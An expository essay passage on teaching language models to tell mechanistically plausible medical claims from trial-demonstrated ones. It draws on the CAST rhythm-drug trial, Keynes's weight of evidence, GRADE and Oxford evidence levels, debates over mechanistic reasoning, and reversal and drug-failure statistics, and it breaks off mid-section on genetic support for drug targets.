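# Teaching language models to separate mechanistically plausible claims from empirically demonstrated ones

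## What separates a plausible mechanism from a demonstrated effect

A claim that a medical treatment works is mechanism-only if its only support is reasoning about the body, for example that a drug should help patients because it acts on a process that matters in their disease. The claim is demonstrated if it is supported by studies that compared the outcome itself in people who did and did not get the treatment. Some treatments with plausible mechanisms turned out to do nothing, or to do harm, when studies made that comparison. Language models can present both kinds of claim in the same fluent prose, and a reader may have no way to tell them apart.

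The usual example is encainide and flecainide, two drugs for irregular heart rhythm. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats, contractions that start too early in the heart's lower chambers, and these people have a higher risk of sudden death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) reproduces the philosopher Jeremy Howick's account of the reasoning at the time. Extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic electrical rhythm that soon kills, and large population studies linked a quarter to a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Because the drugs suppressed extra beats, doctors believed they would save lives and prescribed them widely. By then, hospitals had treated extra beats for two decades without empirical evidence that treatment helped, according to the review *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of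 premature ventricular complexes*.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the belief. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, after a pilot study that Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes as encouraging. Every patient first tried one or more of the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats decreased were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo, an inert pill. The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached this stage by March 1989. The drugs had therefore already reduced extra beats in everyone whose survival the trial went on to compare.

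The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that, in the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

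### The basic terms

*Reinforced reasoning in medicine* (Auker‐Howlett and Wilde, 2019) defines a mechanism as a structure that performs some regular function through its parts, their activities and their organisation. The drug flecainide, whose mechanism is fairly well understood, slows electrical impulses in heart muscle by blocking the sodium channels that let them start and spread.

Outcome data measure the result people care about. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the American drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, reserves "clinical outcome" for how a person feels, functions or survives. A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for one of these. Extra beats stood in for death with encainide and flecainide, and blood pressure often stands in for stroke. Surrogates make trials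 shorter, smaller and cheaper, and they are common. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main measure, depending on the field and the definition. Some surrogates are well supported, but the glossary calls one "validated" only when clinical data give strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit to patients. If a surrogate has a strong rationale but not enough such data, as was the case with suppression of extra beats, the glossary calls it only "reasonably likely".

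CAST was a randomised trial, which means it assigned patients to treatments by chance, so that any other differences between the groups were also due to chance. Two details in Pratt and Moyé's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* show why this was necessary. Pharmaceutical databases already held records of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs, with no indication of the danger. The placebo group in CAST also had an unusually low rate of arrhythmic death, about the same as earlier trials had found in heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia. Without a placebo group, doctors could only have compared the deaths on the drugs with the number expected in such patients. The difference would have looked smaller, and they might have missed it.

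A single trial can still mislead, so researchers use systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine all the studies on one question by a stated method. Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993), in *Effects of Prophylactic Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, pooled 138 randomised trials with some 98,000 patients, including unpublished trials. More patients died on class I drugs, the group that includes encainide and flecainide, than on control treatment (660 of 11,712 against 571 of 11,517). Fewer died on beta-blockers than on control treatment (1,464 of 26,973 against 1,727 of 26,295). Amiodarone looked promising on limited data, and calcium channel blockers showed no benefit. It is plausible that all four treatments steady the heart, but we could not have told from that alone which ones would reduce deaths.

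### Truth, probability, kind and amount

The claim "encainide and flecainide prevent deaths in heart attack survivors with extra beats" raises four separate questions, which ordinary wording tends to conflate.

| Question | Before CAST | After CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | No | No |
| How probable does it look? | Likely, to many doctors | Very unlikely |
| What kind of evidence bears on it? | Reasoning from mechanism, and surrogate outcomes | A randomised comparison of deaths |
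| How much evidence is there? | A lot about extra beats, very little about deaths | 1,498 patients and 89 deaths |

The evidence about the sentence changed in 1989, and so did the probability a sensible person would give it, but its truth did not. An assistant that called the sentence "likely" in 1987 would have reported medical opinion accurately, but would have left out that nobody had properly checked. The trial's own investigators said plainly that whether the drugs reduced the risk was "not known".

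Evidence can also be of the right kind but too limited in amount. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a critique of how trials report their secondary results, describes a small randomised trial of another rhythm drug, lorcainide. Within six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. These deaths were the right kind of evidence about survival, but there was very little of it. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent", adding that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. Their conclusion may be fair as a statement about heart rhythm, but a patient who hears the word "effective" will probably think it refers to survival.

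### Two claims at the same probability

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He held that probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. He gave the example of two urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in unknown proportions, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half from either urn, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first urn.

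The practical difference shows up when new data arrive. Suppose researchers test drugs on matched pairs of patients, one of whom gets the drug and the other a placebo, and note which of the two does better. Someone gives a 70% probability that the drug patient will do better in the next pair, and gives it for two different drugs. Drug B has 1,000 pairs behind it, and the drug patient did better in 700. Drug A has no pairs behind it, only a mechanism, which this person treats as worth ten pairs, seven of them in the drug's favour. (Ten is an arbitrary figure. What a good mechanism is really worth depends on how often such treatments fail in trials.) If the earlier evidence is worth *m* pairs with a share *p* in favour, and *s* of *n* new pairs favour the drug, a standard Bayesian rule gives the new probability:

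(*pm* + *s*) / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose we then test each drug on 20 new pairs of patients, and the patient given the drug does better in only 5. Drug A's estimate falls to (7 + 5) / (10 + 20), or 40%, while Drug B's falls to (700 + 5) / (1,000 + 20), or about 69%. Both estimates were 70% before the trial, so a list of probabilities would not have shown that Drug A's would fall much further after the same result.

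Keynes was unsure how much this mattered. He found it hard to think of a clear example in which weight should change a decision, and saw no obvious principle for how much evidence to collect before acting. Two drugs at 70% may be equally good choices for a patient who must choose today and can't choose again later. Weight matters more to someone who could wait for a trial or pay for one, or who is deciding whether to write the claim into a guideline.

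Philosophers have also disputed Keynes's view that relevant evidence always adds weight. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes an urn with 90 red and 10 blue tickets, where the chance of drawing blue is 10%. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where between 20% and 100% of the tickets are blue. You now have more evidence but a less precise probability. Peden defends a measure from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, which defines weight as 1 minus the width of the range of probabilities that the evidence allows. On that measure, the new evidence lowers the weight from 1 to 0.2.

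Doctors face this situation all the time, when a patient is unlike the people in the trial. Most CAST patients entered within 30 days of a heart attack, and many had weakened hearts. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accept the trial's result for patients like these, but argue that doctors have wrongly applied it to people with stable disease and normal heart function. More recent data on such people are mostly reassuring, but they come largely from observational studies, in which doctors chose who got the drug. The review treats these data as grounds for new trials rather than for changing practice.

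### A tested mechanism and a good story

The evidence behind a "mechanism-only" claim can range from a plausible story to several well-supported causal steps. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde argue that reasoning from a mechanism must start from evidence that the mechanism exists, and that a psychologically compelling story does not qualify. Encainide and flecainide had much more than a story behind them. Laboratory work can show that flecainide blocks sodium channels, heart monitors showed that the extra beats went away, and population studies linked those beats to sudden death. But no one had tested whether removing the beats would remove the danger. That assumption would be wrong if the extra beats were mainly a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death.

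Another of their examples, taken from the philosopher Miriam Solomon, shows the same pattern. Researchers had strong evidence that oestrogens change the fats in the blood, and predicted from it that oestrogens would reduce deaths from heart disease. The prediction was false. Experiments can establish every step before the outcome without establishing the outcome itself, because other mechanisms in the body, which researchers haven't accounted for, can also affect it. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether a mechanism should then count as weak evidence of benefit or as none.

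An effect can also be known before its mechanism is. When the final CAST results came out in 1991, the cause of the extra deaths was unknown, but the finding that the drugs killed people in the trial didn't depend on knowing it. Karakasis and colleagues now offer a plausible explanation: in heart muscle short of oxygen, a drug that slows the electrical impulse can let the impulse circle back and set off the same tissue again. This explanation starts from the same fact about sodium channels that once made the drug look protective, which is some reason to be wary of how easily a mechanism can fit either result.

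### What a language model keeps of its sources

Developers build a language model by training it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely. Further training on sample answers, and on ratings of the model's own answers, turns the model into an assistant. The basic procedure applies the same rule to a sentence from a trial report as to one from a supplement seller's website, and no step records the source of a claim.

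A model can still learn about evidence from text. Medical writing often names its trials, so a model can learn that CAST took place and what it found. But nothing guarantees that this knowledge will accompany the claim it bears on. An assistant that searches for documents as it answers can at least cite sources, though it still has to work out what kind of evidence they contain.

How often a claim appears in print is a poor guide to how well it is supported. The philosopher Bennett Holman, whose reconstruction Leefmann accepts for the sake of argument, holds that experts disagreed about the rhythm drugs well before CAST. Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of the idea that extra heartbeats trigger sudden death, wanted to suppress them in only a minority of patients. According to Holman, a conference that the regulator organised with the drug companies decided that suppressing extra beats was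 an adequate test for approval, and the companies then promoted the drugs partly by getting the same study published in several journals. Text used to train a language model would therefore include that study several times and underrepresent the experts who had doubts.

Researchers usually judge a model's stated confidence by its calibration. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence are true. Calibration is useful, but a model can be well calibrated overall without distinguishing demonstrated claims from mechanism-only claims at all. For example, a model might give 70% confidence to each of 200 claims about treatments. If 90 of the 100 demonstrated claims are true and 50 of the 100 mechanism-only claims are true, the total is 140 out of 200, or exactly 70%. The model appears perfectly calibrated, yet anyone who relies on its mechanism-only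 claims will be wrong half the time. Checking calibration separately for each group would expose the problem, but someone would first have to sort the claims by the evidence behind them.

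## How medicine grades evidence, and the dispute over mechanisms

Medicine has schemes for sorting claims by the evidence behind them. Most put reasoning from mechanism at the bottom or leave it out, and some philosophers of medicine think this is a mistake. Anyone who wants a language model to label its claims has to take some position on this dispute, because they must decide how to label claims supported by mechanistic reasoning.

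### The Oxford levels

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine publishes a one-page table of evidence levels. Its introductory guide, Oxford CEBM (2011), presents the table as a shortcut for people who have minutes or hours to find the best evidence. They should think of five boxes, open the top one first, and move down only if it is empty. For the question of whether a treatment helps, Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*, fill the boxes like this:

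| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A systematic review of randomised trials, or of trials in which single patients alternate between treatments |
| 2 | A randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | A study that follows treated and untreated people without assigning them by chance |
| 4 | A series of treated cases, a comparison with past patients, or a study that looks back from people with and without the outcome |
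| 5 | Mechanism-based reasoning |

Users can lower the level of evidence if the studies are poor, imprecise, inconsistent or only indirectly relevant, or if the effect is very small, and can raise it if the effect is large. The guide warns that lower-level evidence is sometimes more convincing than higher-level evidence, as when an observational study finds a dramatic effect and a systematic review covers only a few inconclusive trials. It also warns that a level is not a recommendation, since a well-proven benefit may be too small to matter to the patient.

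### GRADE, step by step

Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate evidence, and Cochrane reviews, a large series of systematic reviews, use it too. Raters assess a whole body of evidence rather than a single study, and they rate each outcome separately, so the evidence on a drug can have high certainty for its effect on pain and low certainty for its effect on death. High certainty means that the raters are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, low certainty means it may be substantially different, and very low certainty means it is probably substantially different.

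Raters first fix the question: which patients, which treatment, compared with what, and for which outcome. Randomised trials then start at high certainty and observational studies at low. Raters can take off one or two levels for each of five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies have flaws, such as many patients dropping out.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
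- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question. Surrogate outcomes belong here.
- **Imprecision:** the range of effects compatible with the data is so wide that the two ends would lead to different decisions.
- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results are probably missing.

Raters can rate evidence up for three reasons, which they use mainly for observational studies: the effect is large, it grows with the dose, or the remaining differences between the groups would hide an effect rather than create one. A good mechanism is not among the reasons to rate evidence up or down. Raters applying GRADE to the evidence available in 1987 could have given high certainty to the claim that encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats, but they would have had to treat the same trials as indirect evidence for the claim that the drugs prevent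 deaths.

Two trials of masks show how a rating works in practice. Ratnayake (2026), in *Mechanisms Matter*, summarises them as part of an argument about GRADE. Both compared ordinary surgical masks with N95 respirators, which fit closely and filter better, and both counted laboratory-confirmed influenza in health workers. In the trial by Loeb and colleagues (2009), with 446 Ontario nurses, 2.8% of the mask group and 1.8% of the respirator group caught it. In the trial by Radonovich and colleagues (2019), at 137 American outpatient sites, the figures were 7.2% and 8.2%. A rater might reason as follows (these judgements are an illustration, not a published rating):

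| Step | Judgement | Certainty so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Both studies are randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | Staff knew what they were wearing, but that can hardly change a laboratory result | High |
| Inconsistency | The results lean in opposite directions, but their ranges overlap | High |
| Imprecision | The larger trial is compatible with anything from 0.5 percentage points fewer infections with respirators to 2.5 more, and the smaller trial's range is wider still | Moderate |
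| Publication bias | No sign of missing trials, though two trials are too few to test for it | Moderate |
| Indirectness | Depends on the question | Moderate or low |

The last step, judging whether the evidence is direct, is the difficult one. Staff in both trials wore their masks or respirators mainly when they were within a metre or two of a patient with a respiratory illness. If the question is whether respirators work better than masks when used that way, the evidence is direct and the rating stays at moderate. But a hospital may want to know whether staff should wear respirators for the whole shift. If influenza spreads mostly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, this difference hardly matters. If it spreads in fine particles that hang in the air, staff in both groups could have caught it while their faces were uncovered, and the trials could have missed a real benefit. In that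 case, the rater would reduce the rating to low.

So a rater can't judge indirectness here without a view about mechanism, and Ratnayake complains that reviewers seldom state theirs. A third trial, by MacIntyre and colleagues (2013), did test continuous respirator use. Any respiratory illness affected 17.1% of staff in masks, 11.8% of those who wore respirators only for risky procedures, and 7.2% of those who wore them throughout. That fits the theory of airborne particles, but confirmed influenza was rare in all three groups (0.2%, 0.4% and 0.5%), so the trial provides little evidence about influenza itself.

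The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, assigns letters based on the size of the net benefit (benefit minus harm) and how certain the panel is of it. An A requires high certainty of a substantial net benefit. A B requires high certainty of a moderate benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one. A C means at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small, and a D means moderate or high certainty that there is no net benefit or that the harms outweigh the benefits. The panel gives an "I statement" when the evidence is insufficient to judge. An I does not rank below a D, because a D requires good evidence that something does not help.

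### Trials as black boxes

The group that launched evidence-based medicine wrote in 1992 that the approach "de-emphasizes" intuition, unsystematic experience and "pathophysiologic rationale" (reasoning from how a disease works) as "sufficient grounds for clinical decision making". Kelly (2018) notes in *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence-based medicine* that the group still thought doctors needed to understand mechanisms, but held that this was not enough to guide practice.

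A trial can test whether a treatment works without anyone knowing how it works. Researchers give the treatment to one group and not to another, then compare the outcomes. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) lists treatments that doctors accepted on this basis, including aspirin for pain, which they used long before anyone knew how it worked, and general anaesthesia, which they still don't fully understand.

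Reasoning from mechanism without a trial has led to bad medical advice. Aronson (2016), in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, gives the example of the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock, who reasoned that a baby lying on its back might inhale vomit and die. Parents followed his advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs.

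Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case, because both a mechanism and a correlation supported it. Howick describes a study that compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, in which the users seemed to have lower death rates from everything except cancer. The proposed mechanism was that oestrogen changed blood fats, and it also appeared to widen blood vessels and reduce clotting. But researchers noticed that women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Since hormones don't prevent murder, the two groups must have differed in other ways. A randomised trial published in 2002 then found more cardiovascular disease and breast cancer among women on combined hormones than among women on placebo. Some researchers now argue that hormones protect the heart only in women in their fifties, but others dispute this.

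### Howick's conditions

Howick does not conclude that mechanisms are worthless as evidence. He defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inference from a treatment to an outcome that patients care about, by way of the relevant mechanisms. A true description of one mechanism is not evidence of benefit until someone has built the rest of the chain. He accepts the chain as evidence on two conditions:

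1. Knowledge of the mechanisms is "not incomplete". Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and have established how they behave under treatment.
2. The reasoning explicitly allows for the fact that mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability.

The second condition exists because bodies often respond in unexpected ways. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen what they are meant to treat. The reasoning behind encainide and flecainide failed the first condition, because nobody had established how removing the extra heartbeats would affect survival.

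His example of reasoning that passes is radiotherapy for large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Shrinking an obstruction should make breathing easier, so Howick thinks doctors could have concluded that the treatment improves breathing without a further trial. Researchers ran one anyway and found that breathing did improve. However, clinical studies had already measured most of this chain, and only the last step, a simple mechanical one, came from reasoning. Few drugs have such a short gap between the effects researchers have measured and the outcome patients want.

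The philosopher Miriam Solomon takes a stricter view, which Auker‐Howlett and Wilde describe: mechanisms can suggest treatments, but only trials should be used to test them. She doubts that anyone's knowledge of the body is complete enough to support a prediction, and thinks a mechanism often gives the illusion of a complete story. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde reply that this is at most an objection to relying on mechanisms alone.

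### Correlation and mechanism together

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson took a stronger position in 2007. They wrote that to establish causal claims, "scientists need the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies", where a dependency is a correlation of the kind a trial can reveal. On this view, known as the Russo-Williamson thesis, scientists have to establish both the correlation and the mechanism, because a correlation can arise from chance, bias or some third factor, and a treatment that really is the cause must act through some mechanism.

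They argued partly from history. Ignaz Semmelweis showed in the 1840s that antiseptic handwashing reduced deaths from childbed fever, but other doctors rejected his results, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain them. Scientists likewise didn't fully accept that smoking causes lung cancer until they knew of a mechanism. Howick draws the opposite lesson, that the comparisons between groups were right and people died because of the demand for a mechanism.

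Williamson argued that Howick had misread the thesis. He said it requires evidence that a suitable mechanism exists, not an account of how it works, and that a randomised trial could itself supply that evidence. Howick found this circular, because a trial reveals a mechanism only if we assume that every real effect has one. If a good trial can meet both requirements, the thesis requires little more than ordinary evidence-based medicine does. If the evidence of a mechanism must come from elsewhere, the thesis is more demanding, and it is hard to see how aspirin could have counted as an established painkiller before anyone studied how it worked.

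The thesis has since grown into a wider theory called Evidential Pluralism. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, including Williamson, 2026) defines the theory by two commitments: scientists establish a causal claim by establishing both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for its size, and they evaluate the claim by examining studies of both. Clarke and colleagues, quoted by Auker‐Howlett and Wilde, compare this combination to reinforced concrete, in which steel resists tension and concrete resists compression. A mechanism makes it less likely that a correlation is spurious, while a correlation shows the net effect of all the mechanisms at work, including unknown ones.

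Auker‐Howlett and Wilde give the example of interferon for hepatitis C. Ordinary interferon left the body so quickly that patients on three doses a week had two days without a useful amount in the blood. Attaching a polymer kept the drug in the body longer, which was a reason to expect the new version to clear the virus better and to believe trials in which it did. The mechanism adds evidence here, though the outcome was virus in the blood six months after treatment, a surrogate for liver disease and death.

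Critics have raised several objections to giving mechanisms this role:

- **Mechanistic studies are poor evidence.** Jones and colleagues call this a category error. A mechanistic study is any study that tests part of a mechanism, and it can be a randomised trial as easily as a laboratory experiment, so reviewers should check each study for bias according to its design.
- **More judgement means more room for bias.** A regulator who follows a rule such as "approve after two positive trials" is harder to influence than one who weighs everything. Jones and colleagues answer that reviewers can divide the work among specialists, follow set procedures and search for all the relevant studies.
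- **Drug companies would benefit.** Howick argues that an emphasis on mechanisms would have helped the makers of the rhythm drugs, who wanted approval on the basis of suppressed beats. Jones and colleagues reply that their standard for an established effect is higher than the usual one, because reviewers must also be confident that further research won't overturn it.

The last reply works only if regulators keep to the higher standard. Other critics point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that American regulators approved largely on mechanistic evidence and its maker later abandoned. Evidential Pluralists can reply that a drug with weak evidence of benefit should have failed their test too. But Jones and colleagues support their case with arguments and a trial application of the method to face-mask rules, which don't show whether its verdicts are more reliable than those of ordinary reviews.

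All sides see some use for mechanisms in deciding whether a trial's result applies to other patients. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes four difficulties with this use. One is that the reasoning can be circular, because doctors may need to have studied the new patients already to know that a mechanism works the same way in them.

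### Homeopathy and implausible treatments

Reasoning about mechanisms can also count against a treatment, as it does with homeopathy. Homeopaths dilute a substance many times, shaking it at each stage, and believe that further dilution makes the remedy stronger. Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, reconstructs the critics' argument in two steps: it is very implausible that any mechanism could make the diluted ingredient effective, and if so, the ingredient is very unlikely to be effective. Even if this argument is right, patients may still feel better because they expect to.

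The committee, which reported in 2010, agreed that the theory behind homeopathy was scientifically implausible but gave this almost no weight. It reasoned that some treatments had worked before anyone knew how, and that randomised trials should decide. Turner thinks the committee confused two situations. Doctors once used aspirin without knowing its mechanism, whereas critics of homeopathy say that chemistry and physics give positive reasons to think it can't have one. He argues that the critics' reasoning would meet Howick's conditions, suitably adapted, if what the committee said about the science is true, but he takes no position on whether it is.

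The probability that a treatment works after a positive trial depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the treatment works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 16. Someone who gave the treatment a 50% chance of working should now give it 94%, but someone who gave it 1 in 10,000 should still give it less than 0.2%. GRADE raters would initially rate the evidence from a randomised homeopathy trial as high certainty, as they would for any randomised trial, and chemical implausibility is not one of the five reasons for lowering that rating.

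Howick prefers to deal with implausible results by examining the trials more closely. He discusses a deliberately absurd study in which the researcher randomly divided 3,393 hospital patients from the 1990s into groups in 2000 and had someone pray for one group. The groups differed significantly in length of stay and duration of fever, even though the stays and fevers had ended several years before the prayers. Howick points out that deaths did not differ significantly, that the other differences were tiny, and that it is unclear whether the researcher had chosen those outcomes in advance. These are good reasons to doubt the study, but many readers would not have looked for them if the result had been believable.

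Mechanisms can be much stronger evidence against a treatment than for one, provided that the science is as settled as the critics say. A drug will help only if every link between it and the patient's outcome holds, so a single necessary link that is impossible is enough to predict failure. A hierarchy that ranks all mechanistic evidence at the bottom does not reflect this difference.

### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

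Some patients have mutations so rare that no one could assemble a conventional randomised trial for them. The American drug regulator, the FDA, has proposed giving mechanism more weight in such cases. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), FDA officials announced the idea as a new "pathway" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025. The agency called it a framework in draft guidance issued on 23 February 2026. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* explains that the FDA is not creating a new approval pathway and that developers must still meet the existing legal standards.

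The framework covers treatments made for individual patients or small groups, such as genome editing. European Pharmaceutical Review lists the main criteria. Developers must identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the therapy targets it or a closely related process, and have good data on how the disease progresses without treatment. They must confirm that the therapy reached or edited its target. For traditional approval, they must also show an improvement in clinical outcomes, the course of the disease, or an established biomarker.

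Evidence about the mechanism therefore does not replace evidence that patients improve. Under the draft, as quoted by Becaris Publishing, developers may rely on "a single adequate and well controlled clinical investigation with confirmatory evidence", and data about the mechanism can be part of that confirmatory evidence. The FDA recommends observing patients before treatment begins, and records of untreated patients may serve as the comparison group. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the agency must be able to distinguish improvement due to the treatment from natural change, which for now rules out many rare diseases whose natural course is poorly understood.

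This works best when untreated patients reliably get worse and treated patients clearly get better. Slower decline is harder to recognise without a randomised comparison. According to an article carried by Friends of Cancer Research, patient groups have complained about this and want treatments that slow a disease to qualify, as well as those with dramatic effects.

The FDA's page for *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) marks the February guidance as a draft, "not for implementation". On 27 October the agency issued a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), and invited comments until 27 November. The second draft covers editing products that come in several variants. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes these as therapies for different subsets of patients with the same disease.

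### Why a label should name the kind of evidence

Part of the dispute comes from treating different questions as one. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* (Maziarz, 2023) argues that laboratory research can show that a mechanism links two things, while a randomised trial can show that changing one changes the other. *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence-based medicine era* (Berg, Durrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that evidence hierarchies rank studies by how directly they can inform treatment decisions, not by their scientific value. For example, the evidence that flecainide blocks sodium channels can be excellent and still be poor evidence about how the drug affects survival.

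A label that gives only a rank omits this difference. "Level 5" would apply to the rhythm drugs before their trial, to radiotherapy for breathing before its trial, and to the chemical argument against homeopathy, though these differ greatly in strength and the last is against a treatment rather than for one. A GRADE rating can also mislead. If an assistant attaches "very low certainty" to a mechanism-only claim, a reader may assume that somebody measured the outcome, but badly.

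The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies possible causes of cancer, offers a precedent for separating kinds of evidence. Jones and colleagues describe how separate groups of its experts assess studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in animals, and studies of mechanisms. Each group judges the strength of its own evidence before they all meet to agree on a classification. An assistant could do something similar briefly. In 1987, it could have told a patient that flecainide reliably suppresses extra heartbeats, but that no adequate trial had yet measured whether people who take it live longer.

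## Estimating how often plausible treatments fail when tested

If an assistant tells a patient that no trial has tested a treatment, the patient will want to know how often such treatments work. Researchers have counted failures among established medical practices, drugs in human trials and therapies first tested in animals. Their figures differ widely, in large part because they counted different claims and defined failure differently.

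### Established practices that trials overturned

A medical reversal happens when a later, better study finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or is worse. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Among 7,036 original articles they found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, of which 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested practices already in use. Of those 1,644 trials, 415 had results that went against the practice. They dropped 19 of these because systematic reviews contradicted them, and counted the other 396 as reversals.

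That is 13% of all the trials, or 24% of the trials of established practices. The choice of denominator matters even more in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals, which were 4% of all 1,542 randomised trials in leading cancer journals but 13% of the 495 that tested established practices.

Neither 13% nor 24% is the failure rate of medical practice as a whole. Researchers are more likely to run a trial of an established practice when someone doubts it, and editors of leading journals choose which results to publish. Many practices have never been tested in a trial. The count also includes trials rather than distinct practices, so heart bypass surgery without a heart-lung machine appears at least twice.

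Some of the reversed practices rested on an appealing mechanism. Doctors infused chemotherapy straight into the liver's artery because more of the drug should reach the tumours that way. In a trial with 290 patients, median survival was 14.7 months with this method and 14.8 months with an ordinary drip. A later Cochrane review found that tumours responded better to the liver infusion, but patients lived no longer. Other reversed practices had support beyond a mechanism. The bypass operation, for example, had looked good in observational studies. Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not sort the 396 practices by their original support, so their figure can't be used to estimate how often mechanism-only claims fail.

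A reversal also doesn't prove that a practice does nothing. The team counted a trial as negative if it didn't show that the practice was better. One such trial tested offering yearly mammograms to women in their forties. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the group offered screening, but the data were compatible with anything from 34% lower to 4% higher, so a larger trial might have shown a benefit.

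### Drugs in human trials

Drug developers usually test a new drug in three phases. Phase I mainly checks safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III measures its benefits and harms in larger groups. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each covering one drug for one disease. The last column of this table is the product of Chancellor's success rates.

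| Stage | Programmes that passed | Chance of approval on entering |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 14% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 50% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 92% |

These figures describe drugs that a company thought worth testing in people, usually because they had a proposed mechanism and supporting laboratory results. They understate how many drugs work, because companies also abandon drugs that wouldn't sell. A 2014 analysis of the same database found an overall rate of 10.4%, and Chancellor thinks the rate has fallen since then partly because companies stop weak drugs sooner. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warn that databases curated by the industry may not be representative. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide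 success rates did not change in 2025.

Most drugs that reach phase II fail there, and phase II is usually the first serious test of whether acting on the mechanism helps patients. Drugs designed with AI illustrate the difference between a good molecule and a correct theory of the disease. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, they passed phase I about 80% to 90% of the time but phase II only about 40% of the time, close to the historical norm. Roland likewise found that AI-enabled programmes at small companies did better than their peers in phase I (75% passed) and about the same in phase II. Both samples are small. In most of the programmes Roland describes, AI helped design a molecule for a target that researchers already knew, so it could not have corrected a mistaken belief about what the target does in the disease.

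### Targets with genetic support

Human genetics can provide evidence about whether a drug's target affects a disease in humans. The target is usually a protein, and some people inherit variants of the gene for it. If those people are more or less likely to get the disease, this is evidence that the protein affects it.

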